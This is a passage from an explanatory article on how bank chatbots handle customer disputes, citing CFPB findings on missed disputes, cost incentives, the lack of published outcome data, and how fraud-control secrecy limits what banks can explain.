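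The CFPB also found that some systems recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. Others answer by repeating the information the customer says is wrong.

Current language models interpret complaints much better than the chatbots of 2023 did, so they should miss fewer disputes, but they would not fix the other faults by themselves. A bank still has to let its chatbot open a case, give the case a number and a deadline, and assign it to someone who can return the money. The Bureau noted that automated systems may be less likely than staff to waive a fee, which could discourage a bank from making these changes. It also cited an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per conversation, and passing more customers to staff would reduce that saving.

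These complaints show how chatbots fail but not how often, because someone whose problem a chatbot solved has no reason to write to a regulator, and someone who gave up may not write either. Banks could supply better figures, but the ones they publish tend to count use. Bank of America had reported over a billion interactions with its assistant Erica by October 2022, but that total does not distinguish a customer who corrected an error from one who asked the same question nine times. No bank, insurer or benefits agency appears to have published an evaluation that counts how many wrong decisions an AI agent helped people overturn.

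Fraud control limits what a bank can explain to its customers, even with better software. One complainant's bank had received a transfer but would neither release the money nor send it back, and the customer could discuss it only with bots. A bank may want to keep secret the warning signs it looks for, and if it has reported a transaction to the authorities as suspicious, American law forbids it to tell the customer. An honest customer may therefore get no more explanation than a money launderer would.

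The bank can still tell the honest customer that it has restricted her account, accept her payslips or the contract for the house she is selling, and have a specialist review them by a fixed date, all without revealing what triggered the hold. She would learn very little about the system, but she might get her money back in time to complete the sale.
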